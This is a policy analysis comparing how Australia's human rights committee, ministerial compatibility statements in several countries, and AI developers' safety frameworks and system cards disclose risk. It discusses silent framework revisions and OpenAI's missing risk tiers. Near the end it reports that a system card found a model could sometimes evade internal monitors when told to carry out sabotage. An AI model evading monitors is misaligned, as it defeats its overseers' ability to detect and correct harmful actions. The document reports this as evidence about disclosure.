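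Both cases come from a review in which Fletcher and Coles looked for examples of the committee's impact in ten years of comments on hundreds of bills and 466 delegated rules. The cases show that the committee can change legislation, but not how often it does.

### Why rules change more readily than bills

Many of the successes in the ten-year review involve delegated rules, although these make up a small part of what the committee writes about. Fletcher and Coles suggest this is because officials can fairly easily amend a rule or make a new one, while a minister who wants to change a bill has to do it in front of Parliament.

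By then, the government has usually settled its internal arguments. The political scientist Janet Hiebert, cited in Grenfell and Moulds (2018), *The Role of Committees in Rights Protection in Federal and State Parliaments*, says British governments resist amendments at this stage because a concession could reopen disagreements between colleagues and make the government look weak. Adam Fletcher adds that the Australian government also plans each parliamentary sitting tightly and is usually unwilling to delay a bill over a committee's concerns.

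The committee's objections can also succeed when regulations come up for renewal. For years, regulations on public land around Sydney Harbour banned any public assembly without a permit. The committee questioned the ban when the government extended the expiring regulations, and again when it prepared to replace them. The 2021 version let people assemble if they notified the authority in advance, and the government credited the committee's concerns in the statement of compatibility. Officials had to write new regulations anyway, so accepting the objection took little extra work.

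The same thing can happen when a government reintroduces a bill that lapsed. The government introduced its bill on police powers at airports in 2018. The PJCHR and Parliament's intelligence and security committee both objected that it would let officers order peaceful protesters to move on. The bill lapsed before the 2019 election. The government later brought it back with a protection for lawful protest, and the minister said the changes were consistent with the PJCHR's views.

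The threat of a veto gives the committee some leverage over rules that it lacks over bills. In 2013, one of its members moved to disallow regulations on drug and alcohol testing in the customs service, and the government reintroduced them the following year in a form more compatible with human rights. Members seldom do this, and it does not always work. In 2021 the committee examined a rule that made some parents on welfare take part in a programme called ParentsNext. The minister disclosed that 1,072 participants had lost their payments. The committee unanimously recommended making the programme voluntary. Senator Pat Dodson moved to disallow the relevant parts of the rule, but the Senate split 16 to 16 and the motion failed. Eight months later, the government had still not responded to the committee's report.

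Nobody has published a success rate for rules to compare with one for bills, so the contrast rests on these cases and on the reasons for expecting it. It is still relevant to AI, because a developer can revise its safety framework or add a safeguard to a model with even fewer formal steps than an official needs to amend a rule. A company should therefore find it easy in practice to accept good criticism. But if it does not want to, the American state laws give no outside body a power comparable to the Senate's veto.

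### Changes that leave no trace

Counts of the committee's successes cover only problems that officials didn't fix while drafting. Suppose officials in one country draft ten bills with unjustified limits on privacy, and the duty to write statements leads them to fix eight. The committee objects to the other two, but both pass unchanged. In a second country, officials fix none of the ten, and all ten pass unchanged despite the committee's objections. The committee's success rate is zero in both countries, even though the first has eight better laws.

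Hutchinson borrows the term "iceberg phenomenon" for influence of this kind. The term is a fair description of the problem, but we can't use it to estimate how much hidden influence there is, since a scheme with none would look the same from the outside.

If officials were learning to remove more problems before introducing bills, the committee should have commented on fewer bills over time. Fletcher and Coles report that the number stayed fairly steady from 2014 to 2021, even though the committee was gradually raising its threshold for comment. This is rough evidence against a large and growing improvement in drafting, but it doesn't rule one out, because governments may also have been proposing more intrusive measures, as they did during the pandemic.

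Interviews are a more direct method. Adam Fletcher's book on the scheme's early years draws on interviews with public servants who worked on bills (Crawford 2019). Fletcher concluded that the scheme had a limited effect on the content of legislation between 2012 and 2016.

Some influence has become harder to see since then. In September 2021 the committee told its secretariat to contact departments directly about minor technical problems with delegated rules before reporting on them publicly. If the department fixes the problem, there may be no published objection to count. After such contact, one large department updated its internal guidance and invited the committee's secretary to a training session that more than 70 officials attended. We don't know what, if anything, those officials did differently afterwards.

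The opposite error is to credit the committee with a change that would have happened anyway. A 2020 bill on the questioning powers of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, shows that the committee's influence can be hard to determine even with plenty of documents. The PJCHR asked the minister 51 questions, received a 38-page reply and recommended more safeguards, especially for children and people with disabilities. The intelligence and security committee later recommended stronger safeguards too. The government then amended the bill, mentioning only the intelligence committee in its explanatory documents.

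Adam Fletcher takes this as a sign that the government does not treat concerns seriously enough when they appear only in the PJCHR's reports. Fletcher and Coles also examined the detailed questioning procedures that the government registered two weeks after the bill passed. These included many of the safeguards that the PJCHR had recommended, such as specific protections for people with a disability. Fletcher and Coles infer that officials had used the committee's report without saying so. This is plausible, because the minister had told the committee that the procedures would contain safeguards, and the committee had responded with suggestions. But this also means that the government already planned some safeguards, so we would need a draft of the procedures from before the report to know which ones the committee added.

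In Britain, Conway and Horne (2017) tried to set a consistent rule for such cases in *The Impact of the Joint Committee on Human Rights on Government Legislation*. Both had worked for the Joint Committee, Conway as a clerk and Horne as a deputy legal adviser. They recorded all of its conclusions and recommendations from the three parliamentary sessions from 2014 to 2017 and identified those that sought to amend a government bill. They then checked whether the government or any member had taken each one forward, and whether an amendment succeeded. They counted a recommendation as having an impact only where there was direct evidence that it had helped to bring about the change. Former committee staff helped verify some of these judgements, and Conway and Horne acknowledged that a few were bound to be subjective.

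Conway and Horne's rule guards against false credit better than a comparison of texts would, but it misses cases where a minister adopts a suggestion without saying so. The British and Australian studies also count different things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. If a committee makes ten recommendations on one bill and the government accepts one, Conway and Horne would record one success and nine failures, while Williams and Reynolds would count a single finding that might have had an effect.

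### The statement and the committee

Most of this evidence is about the committee, whose successes should not be credited to the statement. All federal bills need a statement, so we can hold that part of the scheme constant and compare what different reviewers achieved. Grenfell and Moulds report that the intelligence and security committee made 109 recommendations on four counter-terrorism bills in 2014 and 2015. The government accepted all the recommendations, and 63 amendments followed. Williams and Reynolds could find only a few certain successes for the PJCHR over roughly the same period.

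The comparison is imperfect. Grenfell and Moulds warn that some of the 63 amendments were minor or did nothing for human rights, and a committee can achieve a high acceptance rate by recommending what the government is already willing to do. However, most of the 26 amendments to a later bill to strip some dual nationals of citizenship for terrorism strengthened protections. The intelligence committee also has advantages that do not come from the statement of compatibility. It can comment on the policy behind a bill, while the PJCHR usually considers only whether the text complies with the treaties, and the government pays the intelligence committee more attention.

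Williams and Reynolds blame the scheme's poor results partly on the absence of courts, since a minister risks little by ignoring the committee. Adding courts may not be enough, at least for the most popular bills. Between 2009 and 2014, Australia's three largest states passed 11 bills against motorcycle gangs without amendment. Three of those bills passed in Victoria, where a committee examines bills for compliance with a charter of rights and the charter also gives courts a role. These bills are a hard test, because few politicians want to be seen defending criminal gangs.

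Rules that did not need a statement give a sense of what the statement itself contributes. Australia exempts delegated rules that Parliament cannot veto, which included many of its emergency measures against COVID-19. In 2020, the health minister restricted entry to remote communities, many of whose residents were Indigenous. The committee asked how this was compatible with freedom of movement and equality. The minister's first reply did not address those rights. After a second request, the minister explained that an outbreak would pose greater health risks to Indigenous residents, and the committee accepted that the restrictions were justified.

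The committee could obtain a justification without a statement, but it had to ask twice while the restrictions were already in force. A good statement would have supplied the explanation on the first day. In 2021 the minister temporarily banned travellers from India, including Australian citizens, and again no statement was required. The committee could not assess whether the ban was proportionate because the reply it received was too brief. A statement would at least have required the government to address human rights before anyone asked, though it could have been just as brief.

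A government can get better at explaining how a law affects rights without improving the law. Since 2013 the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights has questioned Australia's sanctions regime, under which the foreign minister can freeze a person's assets and have their visa cancelled. At first, the statements of compatibility did not recognise that sanctions limited anyone's rights. After years of correspondence, they regularly acknowledged that sanctions might limit rights. As of the ten-year review in 2022, the government had not added the safeguards that the committee recommended.

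## Who sets the standard, and how statements become boilerplate

Legislators who require a compliance statement have to decide who writes it and set the threshold for how serious a doubt must be before the writer has to admit it. Canada's experience shows how much the threshold matters. Its justice minister must tell Parliament when a government bill is inconsistent with constitutional rights, but in 35 years no minister made a report. The courts accepted this because they agreed that the minister need only report a bill that nobody could credibly defend. Australia requires sponsors of bills to give reasons for their conclusions. Researchers who checked those reasons found some careful analysis, but also a good deal of boilerplate, standard wording that could accompany almost any bill.

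### One doubtful bill under four laws

Suppose a government proposes a bill that would let police search the phones of anyone near a protest. Its lawyers have a reasonable argument that the bill respects the right to privacy, but they think there is only a 30% chance that an independent judge would accept it. Countries differ in what the government tells parliament about this doubt.

| | Who makes the statement | When the author must disclose a problem | What Parliament would probably hear |
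|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The minister in charge of the bill | When the bill is not more likely than not to survive in court | The minister cannot state that the bill is compatible |
| Australia | The member introducing the bill | No set threshold, but the statement must assess compatibility | The bill is compatible, with reasons |
| New Zealand | The Attorney-General | When the bill appears inconsistent with rights | A report of inconsistency |
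| Canada | The Minister of Justice | When no credible argument supports the bill | No report |

The British declaration works fairly well for this bill, because the minister has to use the negative form. It works less well for bills above the threshold, because a minister who thinks a surveillance bill has a 55% chance of surviving a court challenge signs the same sentence as one whose bill renames a museum. Readers have to look in a separate document for the reasons.

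A bare declaration may even discourage scrutiny. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Overlapping parliamentary scrutiny* (2015) quotes the legal scholar Rhonda Powell on Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001. Members of Parliament spent 16 hours on its 124 clauses and made no amendments. Powell suggested that the minister's declaration might have acted as a "legitimizing cloak" by giving the impression that someone had already checked the bill. But Parliament might have hurried anyway, because it was legislating soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

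New Zealand gives the job to the Attorney-General instead of the bill's sponsor. Its cabinet rules also require early consultation with the Ministry of Justice on every bill (Rajanayagam, *Does Parliament Do Enough?*, 2015). A specialist who examines every bill should be more consistent than dozens of sponsors and has less at stake in any one bill, though the Attorney-General normally belongs to the same government. But the Attorney-General has to report only when there is a problem, so when there is no report, readers can't tell how carefully anyone checked the bill.

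As written, the Canadian duty closely resembles New Zealand's. In both countries, a legal specialist examines the bill and reports to Parliament only if something is wrong. The main difference is the threshold for reporting.

### The Schmidt case

Canada's *Department of Justice Act* (1985) requires the Minister of Justice to check every government bill for inconsistencies with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights. The minister must report any inconsistency to the House of Commons "at the first convenient opportunity".

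Edgar Schmidt was a lawyer in the Department of Justice from 1999 to 2013, according to the Centre for Free Expression's profile, *Edgar Schmidt*. He drafted bills and examined them against the Charter. At the end of 2012 he took his employer to court over how it interpreted the duty, and the department suspended him without pay, as Global News reported in *Government whistleblower just doing the right thing*.

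Schmidt alleged that the department had been using the wrong test since 1993, with its most senior official's approval (York University's *Amici Curiae*, 2013). He said that officials treated a bill as consistent if they could reasonably argue that it was, even if all their arguments together had a 5% chance of success or less. He wanted the minister to report any bill that was more likely than not to be inconsistent, according to HuffPost's *When Transparency Can Hurt*.

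The government denied using fixed percentages but defended a low threshold. According to its statement of defence, quoted in National Magazine's *The whistleblower*, a credible argument is a reasonable one, made in good faith, that a court could accept. Before reporting a bill, the minister needed "substantial, but not absolute certainty" that it was inconsistent. A government that is nearly certain its own bill is unconstitutional will usually rewrite or drop it, so the minister would rarely have a reason to report anything.

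The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), which intervened in the case, wrote in *Federal Court of Appeal Set a Disturbingly Low Bar for Reporting Charter Problems* that ministers had made no reports in the 35 years since the Charter. Perhaps officials fixed every hopeless bill before its introduction, which would be a real benefit of the examination. But with this threshold, we would expect no reports even if many bills that reached Parliament were probably unconstitutional.

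Schmidt lost in the Federal Court in 2016. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2018) for three main reasons.

The judges began with the wording of the Act, which requires the minister to report bills that are inconsistent with the Charter. Parliament could have told the minister to ensure that bills were consistent, but it didn't. The judges thought Schmidt's test would read a stronger duty into the text.

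The appeal judges also reasoned that the Minister of Justice advises the government and has no formal duty to advise Parliament on whether a bill is constitutional. The government may propose a bill that it can defend in court, even if it will probably lose. In *Schmidt v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2016), the lower court had taken a similar view, saying that Parliament has a "crucial examination role" that it cannot pass to the minister.

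The last, practical reason was that constitutional law is uncertain and the minister has to assess a bill before any court has heard evidence about how it works. The judges concluded that, under these conditions, a report is reliable only if the bill is so deficient that nobody could credibly defend it, according to the summary in Law Times' *Report need be made only when no credible argument proposed legislation met standards*.

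The practical argument is the best of the three, but it doesn't settle what Parliament ought to require. British ministers face much the same uncertainty, and they still have to judge whether a bill is more likely than not to survive. If nobody can be sure about a bill, the minister could also tell Parliament so. The CCLA wanted the public to learn through the duty how far bills comply. Schmidt objected that the ruling left ministers "free to act in ways that they themselves believe is unconstitutional" (Canadian Lawyer, *Former DOJ lawyer calls for amendments after losing Charter challenge*).

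The government had also argued that Parliament alone, not the courts, should decide whether the minister was doing her duty. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this, because judges routinely decide whether officials are complying with a statute. However, it started from the position that the minister's reading of the statute should stand if it was reasonable, and then went further and found it correct. The official the duty was meant to constrain therefore had the first say on what it meant.

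The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear *Edgar Schmidt v. Attorney General of Canada* (2019), so the ruling stands. A separate, newer duty requires the minister to table a statement of each government bill's potential effects on Charter rights. This gives Parliament more material, but it doesn't lower the threshold at which the minister must report an inconsistency.

### How a statement can be correct and tell readers little

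Suppose a minister introduces ten bills, each with a 20% chance of surviving a legal challenge, and has to report only those with a chance of 5% or less, a threshold that Schmidt alleged but the government did not accept. The minister reports none of them. If opponents challenge all ten, the courts will strike down about eight. The minister has still obeyed the law, because there was a credible argument for each bill, and has made no false statement. Under Schmidt's test, the minister would have reported all ten, and about two of those reports would have turned out to be wrong.

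A higher threshold only partly solves the problem. If ten British bills each have a 60% chance of surviving in court, ministers can properly sign positive statements for all ten, but should expect to lose about four of the cases if every bill is challenged.

A reader of a favourable statement learns only that the author's estimate is above the threshold. When the threshold is 5%, that rules out almost nothing. A threshold of 99% would be nearly as unhelpful, since ministers would have to report almost every bill that affected anyone's rights. Parliament would learn more from the estimate or the reasons behind it than from a statement based on any threshold. An AI developer that sets its own threshold for a dangerous model can likewise make a favourable statement easy to justify.

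### Reading the reasons in Australia

Rajanayagam thinks Australia's threshold is low too. He thinks a sponsor may call a bill "compatible" with human rights if that conclusion is reasonably arguable, even if it turns out to be wrong. He argues that Parliament kept the courts out of the scheme because it wanted a debate about rights, and that it would be odd to bind sponsors to foreign courts' rulings instead. But the Attorney-General who introduced the scheme said that Australia should "live up to its obligations" under the treaties, which sounds like a demand for compliance.

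However, Rajanayagam expects sponsors, in return for this latitude, to discuss what courts and United Nations (UN) committees have said about the right in question and explain any disagreement, unless the answer is obvious. A low threshold then does less harm, because readers can follow the argument and check it for errors.

He tested this standard on two packages of legislation, from departments with very different experience of human rights law. The Department of Immigration, which dealt with such questions regularly, wrote a six-page statement on the law for sending asylum seekers to other countries. It covered the rights against ill-treatment and arbitrary detention well but left out the rights to health, work, social security and an adequate standard of living. The department did much worse on a later bill, which extended the policy to people who arrived by boat anywhere in Australia.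 In just over two pages, it copied out the relevant treaty articles, stated the bill's purpose and declared any infringement reasonable without explaining why, a conclusion officials could reuse for almost any bill.

The Treasury had less experience. In 2013 it produced two statements for 12 bills to fund a national disability insurance scheme, and claimed in both that the bills engaged no human rights. The PJCHR found that they engaged several, and raised possible discrimination because the scheme excluded New Zealanders living in Australia without permanent visas. The exclusion may have been lawful, since a UN committee had considered a similar rule on Australian social security in 2008 and found no impermissible discrimination. The Treasury had overlooked a ruling in its favour, which suggests that its officials hadn't checked for rights issues, rather than that they were hiding one.

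Two packages are too few to show how common these failures were. In July 2015, the ALRC reported that the PJCHR's reports since January 2013 had identified over 80 statements that fell short of the committee's expectations, counting a package of bills as one. The ALRC didn't give the total number of statements, so we can't calculate a failure rate. The count also depends on how often the committee chose to complain.

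Bulbeck (2023), in *Governing in Troubled Times*, examined the statements for 46 of the 188 bills that members introduced in the second half of 2019. These were the bills that the committee thought raised human rights concerns. He judged each statement on four equally weighted criteria: whether a reader could understand it without consulting other documents, whether it covered the relevant rights, whether its conclusion was plausible, and whether it properly justified any limits on rights.

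| Bulbeck's rating | Government bills | Other members' bills | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfunctory | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Inadequate | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Adequate | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Good | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Excellent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the statements (54%) were less than adequate. The government did better, with 15 poor statements out of 36. Three of those 15 accompanied spending bills, which the Department of Finance said needed no human rights analysis. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and cover contentious bills, not the many that barely affect anyone's rights.

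Officials were fairly good at naming the relevant rights. They identified all of them in 26 of the 46 statements, and most of the government statements that left any out missed only one. They were much worse at justifying limits on those rights. Only 13 statements contained any evidence, and authors often asserted that a measure was proportionate without considering a milder alternative. For example, the government wanted to make it very hard for people with certain links to terrorism to get bail or parole. It described the threat and a killing by a man on parole, but did not explain why a weaker restriction would fail.

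The sponsors of all 46 bills concluded that their bills were compatible with human rights. The committee's members reached a view on 31 of them, and Bulbeck counts 21 disagreements with the sponsor, 19 by the committee itself and two by dissenting members with whom he sided. The committee isn't always right, and international law leaves room for argument, but none of the sponsors in these disputes acknowledged a plausible case against their own conclusion. Bulbeck knew of no earlier study that had found a sponsor admitting incompatibility. If sponsors always reach the same conclusion, readers can learn only from the reasons they give.

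Those reasons can also mislead. In statements on two bills to regulate trade unions, the government cited a clause in an international labour convention that requires unions to obey the law. It left out the next clause, which bars the law from impairing the rights the convention protects. In another case, it relied on safeguards for people in immigration detention without mentioning that the UN Human Rights Committee had already found them inadequate. These statements were not boilerplate, and Bulbeck could spot the omissions because the government had to set out an argument. The Canadian minister's duty to report never required one for a bill with a credible defence.

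### Whether the statements got better

Bulbeck recounts that George Williams and Lisa Burton read 129 statements from the scheme's first six months and found that most were brief and many lacked rigour. Adam Fletcher then read 239 from 2012 to 2015 and reported "moderate yet relatively steady improvement", although at least half of each year's statements were substandard.

By 2019, Bulbeck thought the improvement had stalled. He kept finding the same faults, such as vague descriptions of bills and missing evidence, even though the committee had published guidance on how to avoid them. In 2018 the committee had announced a project to raise the quality of statements, but he found no mention of it in the next three annual reports. His ratings are weaker evidence of a trend because Adam Fletcher graded statements relative to one another, while Bulbeck used fixed criteria. Quality could have risen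 or fallen even though the two found similar shares of poor statements.

The committee's secretariat takes a more favourable view, attributing part of the fall in the share of bills that drew comment to better-informed departments. But the committee was also raising its threshold for comment, so the fall can't show how much the statements improved. The obvious test would be to apply one fixed set of criteria to statements from the whole period, but nobody has done this.

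### When the reviewer's work becomes routine

Reviewers can fall into a routine too. For *A "Tick and Flick" Exercise*, Mulcahy and Seear interviewed 30 politicians, advisers and staff between 2021 and 2022, all involved in human rights scrutiny in Australia's federal parliament, Victoria, Queensland or the Australian Capital Territory. One politician called the assessments "just a tick and flick exercise", an Australian phrase for approving something without reading it properly. Another rejected that description and remembered "some real engagement" from the committee. The interviews don't show which experience was more common, and they concern the committees' reports more than the statements.

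In 2018 Victoria's scrutiny committee added checkboxes to its reports, one set for the human rights issues a bill raised and another for the recommendation. It still wrote out its analysis, and by 2019 it had dropped the boxes. One adviser said some politicians had found the reports too detailed and wanted something "more readily digestible". Several interviewees blamed a lack of time, since members had many bills to review on top of their other duties.

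Some reports print the legal advice separately from the committee's conclusion. An adviser told Mulcahy and Seear that the advice in these reports might make it perfectly clear that the government had not justified a limit on rights, but the committee would then write, in the bold type that most politicians read, that there might be some issues to raise with the minister.

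## What AI safety frameworks and system cards disclose, and whether developers follow them

In their safety frameworks, AI developers usually explain who decides whether to release a model, but seldom how much risk they would accept. When they revise a framework, their summaries omit most of the changes or describe them vaguely. It is harder to establish whether developers follow their frameworks. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking California's law at least three times in 2026 by not publishing risk assessments that its framework seems to promise. The accusation is strongest on loss of control, where OpenAI published many test results for its latest model but apparently no overall rating. Even there, OpenAI has a defence because its framework is loosely worded.

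### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and twelve of them did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions.

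A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". Under one criterion, a company gets credit for stating the most harm it will accept from each kind of risk, either as a number, such as deaths from a biological attack, or in words.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, so it is fairer to compare the companies with one another. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

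The frameworks were strongest on decision procedures. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Readers therefore can't predict what a company will decide, even if they know which committee will make the decision.

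All twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has yet listed. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written promises, so a company with careful staff and a short document would score badly. They also gave credit for a promise without judging its quality, so a developer could earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it was set too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that they worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the third-placed company.

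A more serious problem is that the scores don't cover the documents the top two companies now use to comply with SB 53. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded its older Responsible Scaling Policy because that was more comprehensive. OpenAI's score is for its Preparedness Framework, and the company has since written another document for the regulators. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, describes Anthropic's compliance document as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. A company has a reason to promise less in the document it designates for compliance, since California can fine it for breaking those promises.

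The newer frameworks are more complete, but some of the same gaps remain. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on their overall safety practices, covers updated frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that the frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

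### Changes that developers do not announce

A developer can revise its framework whenever it likes, so readers also need to know what changed. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how firmly the company is bound, what it will disclose or what happens as a result. For example, he would count replacing "will" with "may" but not renumbering a section.

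Zhu then read the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. He counted a change as announced if a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify, and it has two versions:

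- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes five material changes. It adds a test for manipulation and starts retesting old models half as often, and its changelog reports both. It also changes "we will hire outside testers" to "we may hire outside testers", which the changelog describes only as "we updated our approach to external testing". The company then drops a promise to publish test results and raises the threshold for calling a model dangerous, and the changelog omits both. The lenient rate counts only the two omitted changes, so it is 40%. The strict rate is 60% because it also counts the change to external testing, since a reader can't tell from the changelog whether outsiders will now do more testing or less.

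Eight of the revisions came with an account that Zhu could score in this way. xAI made the other four and published no account of them.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
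| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| All eight | 392 | 64% | 30% |

About a third of the changes fall between the two standards. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the new version it referred only to "historical rates", yet it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In 2026 Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but didn't mention that it was also dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

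Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments. If we include these, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% figure falls to 70%.

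Developers were worse at announcing weakenings than strengthenings. Under the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu suggests that organisations are more forthcoming about what they add than about what they loosen, though he doesn't claim that anyone meant to mislead. However, the gap nearly disappears under the lenient standard, where the figures are 33% and 30%. Developers omitted weakenings altogether about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings too vaguely to be useful.

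The judgement about vagueness is the least reliable part of the study. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the initial coding and Zhu reviewed many of its decisions, but no second person coded any of the changes independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about the line between announced and partially announced. Still, the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the broad finding held when other AI models did the coding.

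The result also depends on how finely we divide the text. If one section contains six commitments and the changelog correctly announces a change to one of them, a reader at least knows to check that section. When Zhu also counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Anyone with both versions of a document can find unannounced changes in seconds by comparing them on a computer, but only if the old text is still available and the reader knows there is a new one. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its address or version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so outsiders can read its list of changes but can't check it.

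California's duty to justify material changes hasn't obviously helped. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five after it, but eight revisions are far too few to measure the law's effect. A company can satisfy the duty by explaining why it changed its framework without listing everything it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of each material change and its direction. Publishing a marked-up copy, or redline, would also work. Anthropic already publishes one for most of its revisions, but it did not for version 3.0, its largest.

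### What developers disclose about particular models

Researchers have graded system cards less systematically than frameworks, and the closest studies measure something slightly different.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. But the researchers changed their criteria between the two editions, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and they added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The fall in the average therefore reflects harder criteria and a different set of companies as well as a change in behaviour. The new entrants can't explain why Meta's own score dropped from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might.

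The index is also a poor guide to safety disclosure. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, but a developer could publish both in full without telling readers whether its model helps people make weapons.

Boilerplate is easier to find in the model cards of downloadable models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that their safety sections often rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or when its safeguards fail. Popular models did not have more thorough documentation than obscure ones. Safety language depended mostly on which company made the model, so user demand and a particular model's risks seem to have little influence on it.

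A longer system card is not necessarily better evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a standard format for reporting AI tests, warns that developers may use a high completeness score as proof that their tests were good. For example, a company could fill in every field about a biology test that was too easy to reveal anything.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is far more informative than a disclaimer. It reports test results for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and for the model's behaviour in simulated work. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also published results that it had commercial reasons to withhold. It rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, and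 reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September and had logged six updates to its system card by the end of the month. One update corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, and another added a warning that seeing no failures in the alignment tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. These corrections are useful, and readers can find them in the public log, but anyone who relied on the card in the first few days had a less careful version.

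### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI has two frameworks. It calls the first, the *Preparedness Framework*, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In May 2026 it published the second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its "Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law. OpenAI says on its website that the new document applies relevant parts of the older approach to specific regulatory obligations.

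The newer framework covers four categories of risk, with up to three tiers in each.

| Category | Tiers defined | How OpenAI qualifies them |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | No specific qualifier |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Focuses on biological and chemical threats |
| Harmful manipulation | None | "Exploratory"; monitoring after release may work better than testing before it |
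| Loss of control | Three | "Exploratory", except for risks from AI improving itself |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had not assigned a tier in any category to the major models it had released since publishing the framework: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards didn't mention the tiers. OpenAI instead rated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not include an assessment of loss of control.

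OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through its system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. OpenAI did not explain in its reply why the tiers were missing. It designated the newer document under Californian law, so it can't disregard that document by citing the older one, although it did write that the two "together" describe its practices.

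The better defence is that OpenAI promised less than Forlini describes. Forlini describes a promise to assess each new model in four categories and give it a tier in each one. OpenAI actually wrote, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which lets it decide that a tier would not be appropriate for a particular model. OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish the tier. It promises to document its results in a report for each model and to publish "details" of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". It might have assigned Astra a tier in every category in an internal file and published other details.

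This defence works for harmful manipulation. OpenAI defined no tiers for it and wrote that it was in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk, so nobody could reasonably expect a rating.

OpenAI didn't state Astra's tier for cyber offence in the card, but this makes little practical difference because readers can work out that it belongs in tier 3. That tier, the highest, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI used almost the same description in the card to explain why Astra was "Critical".

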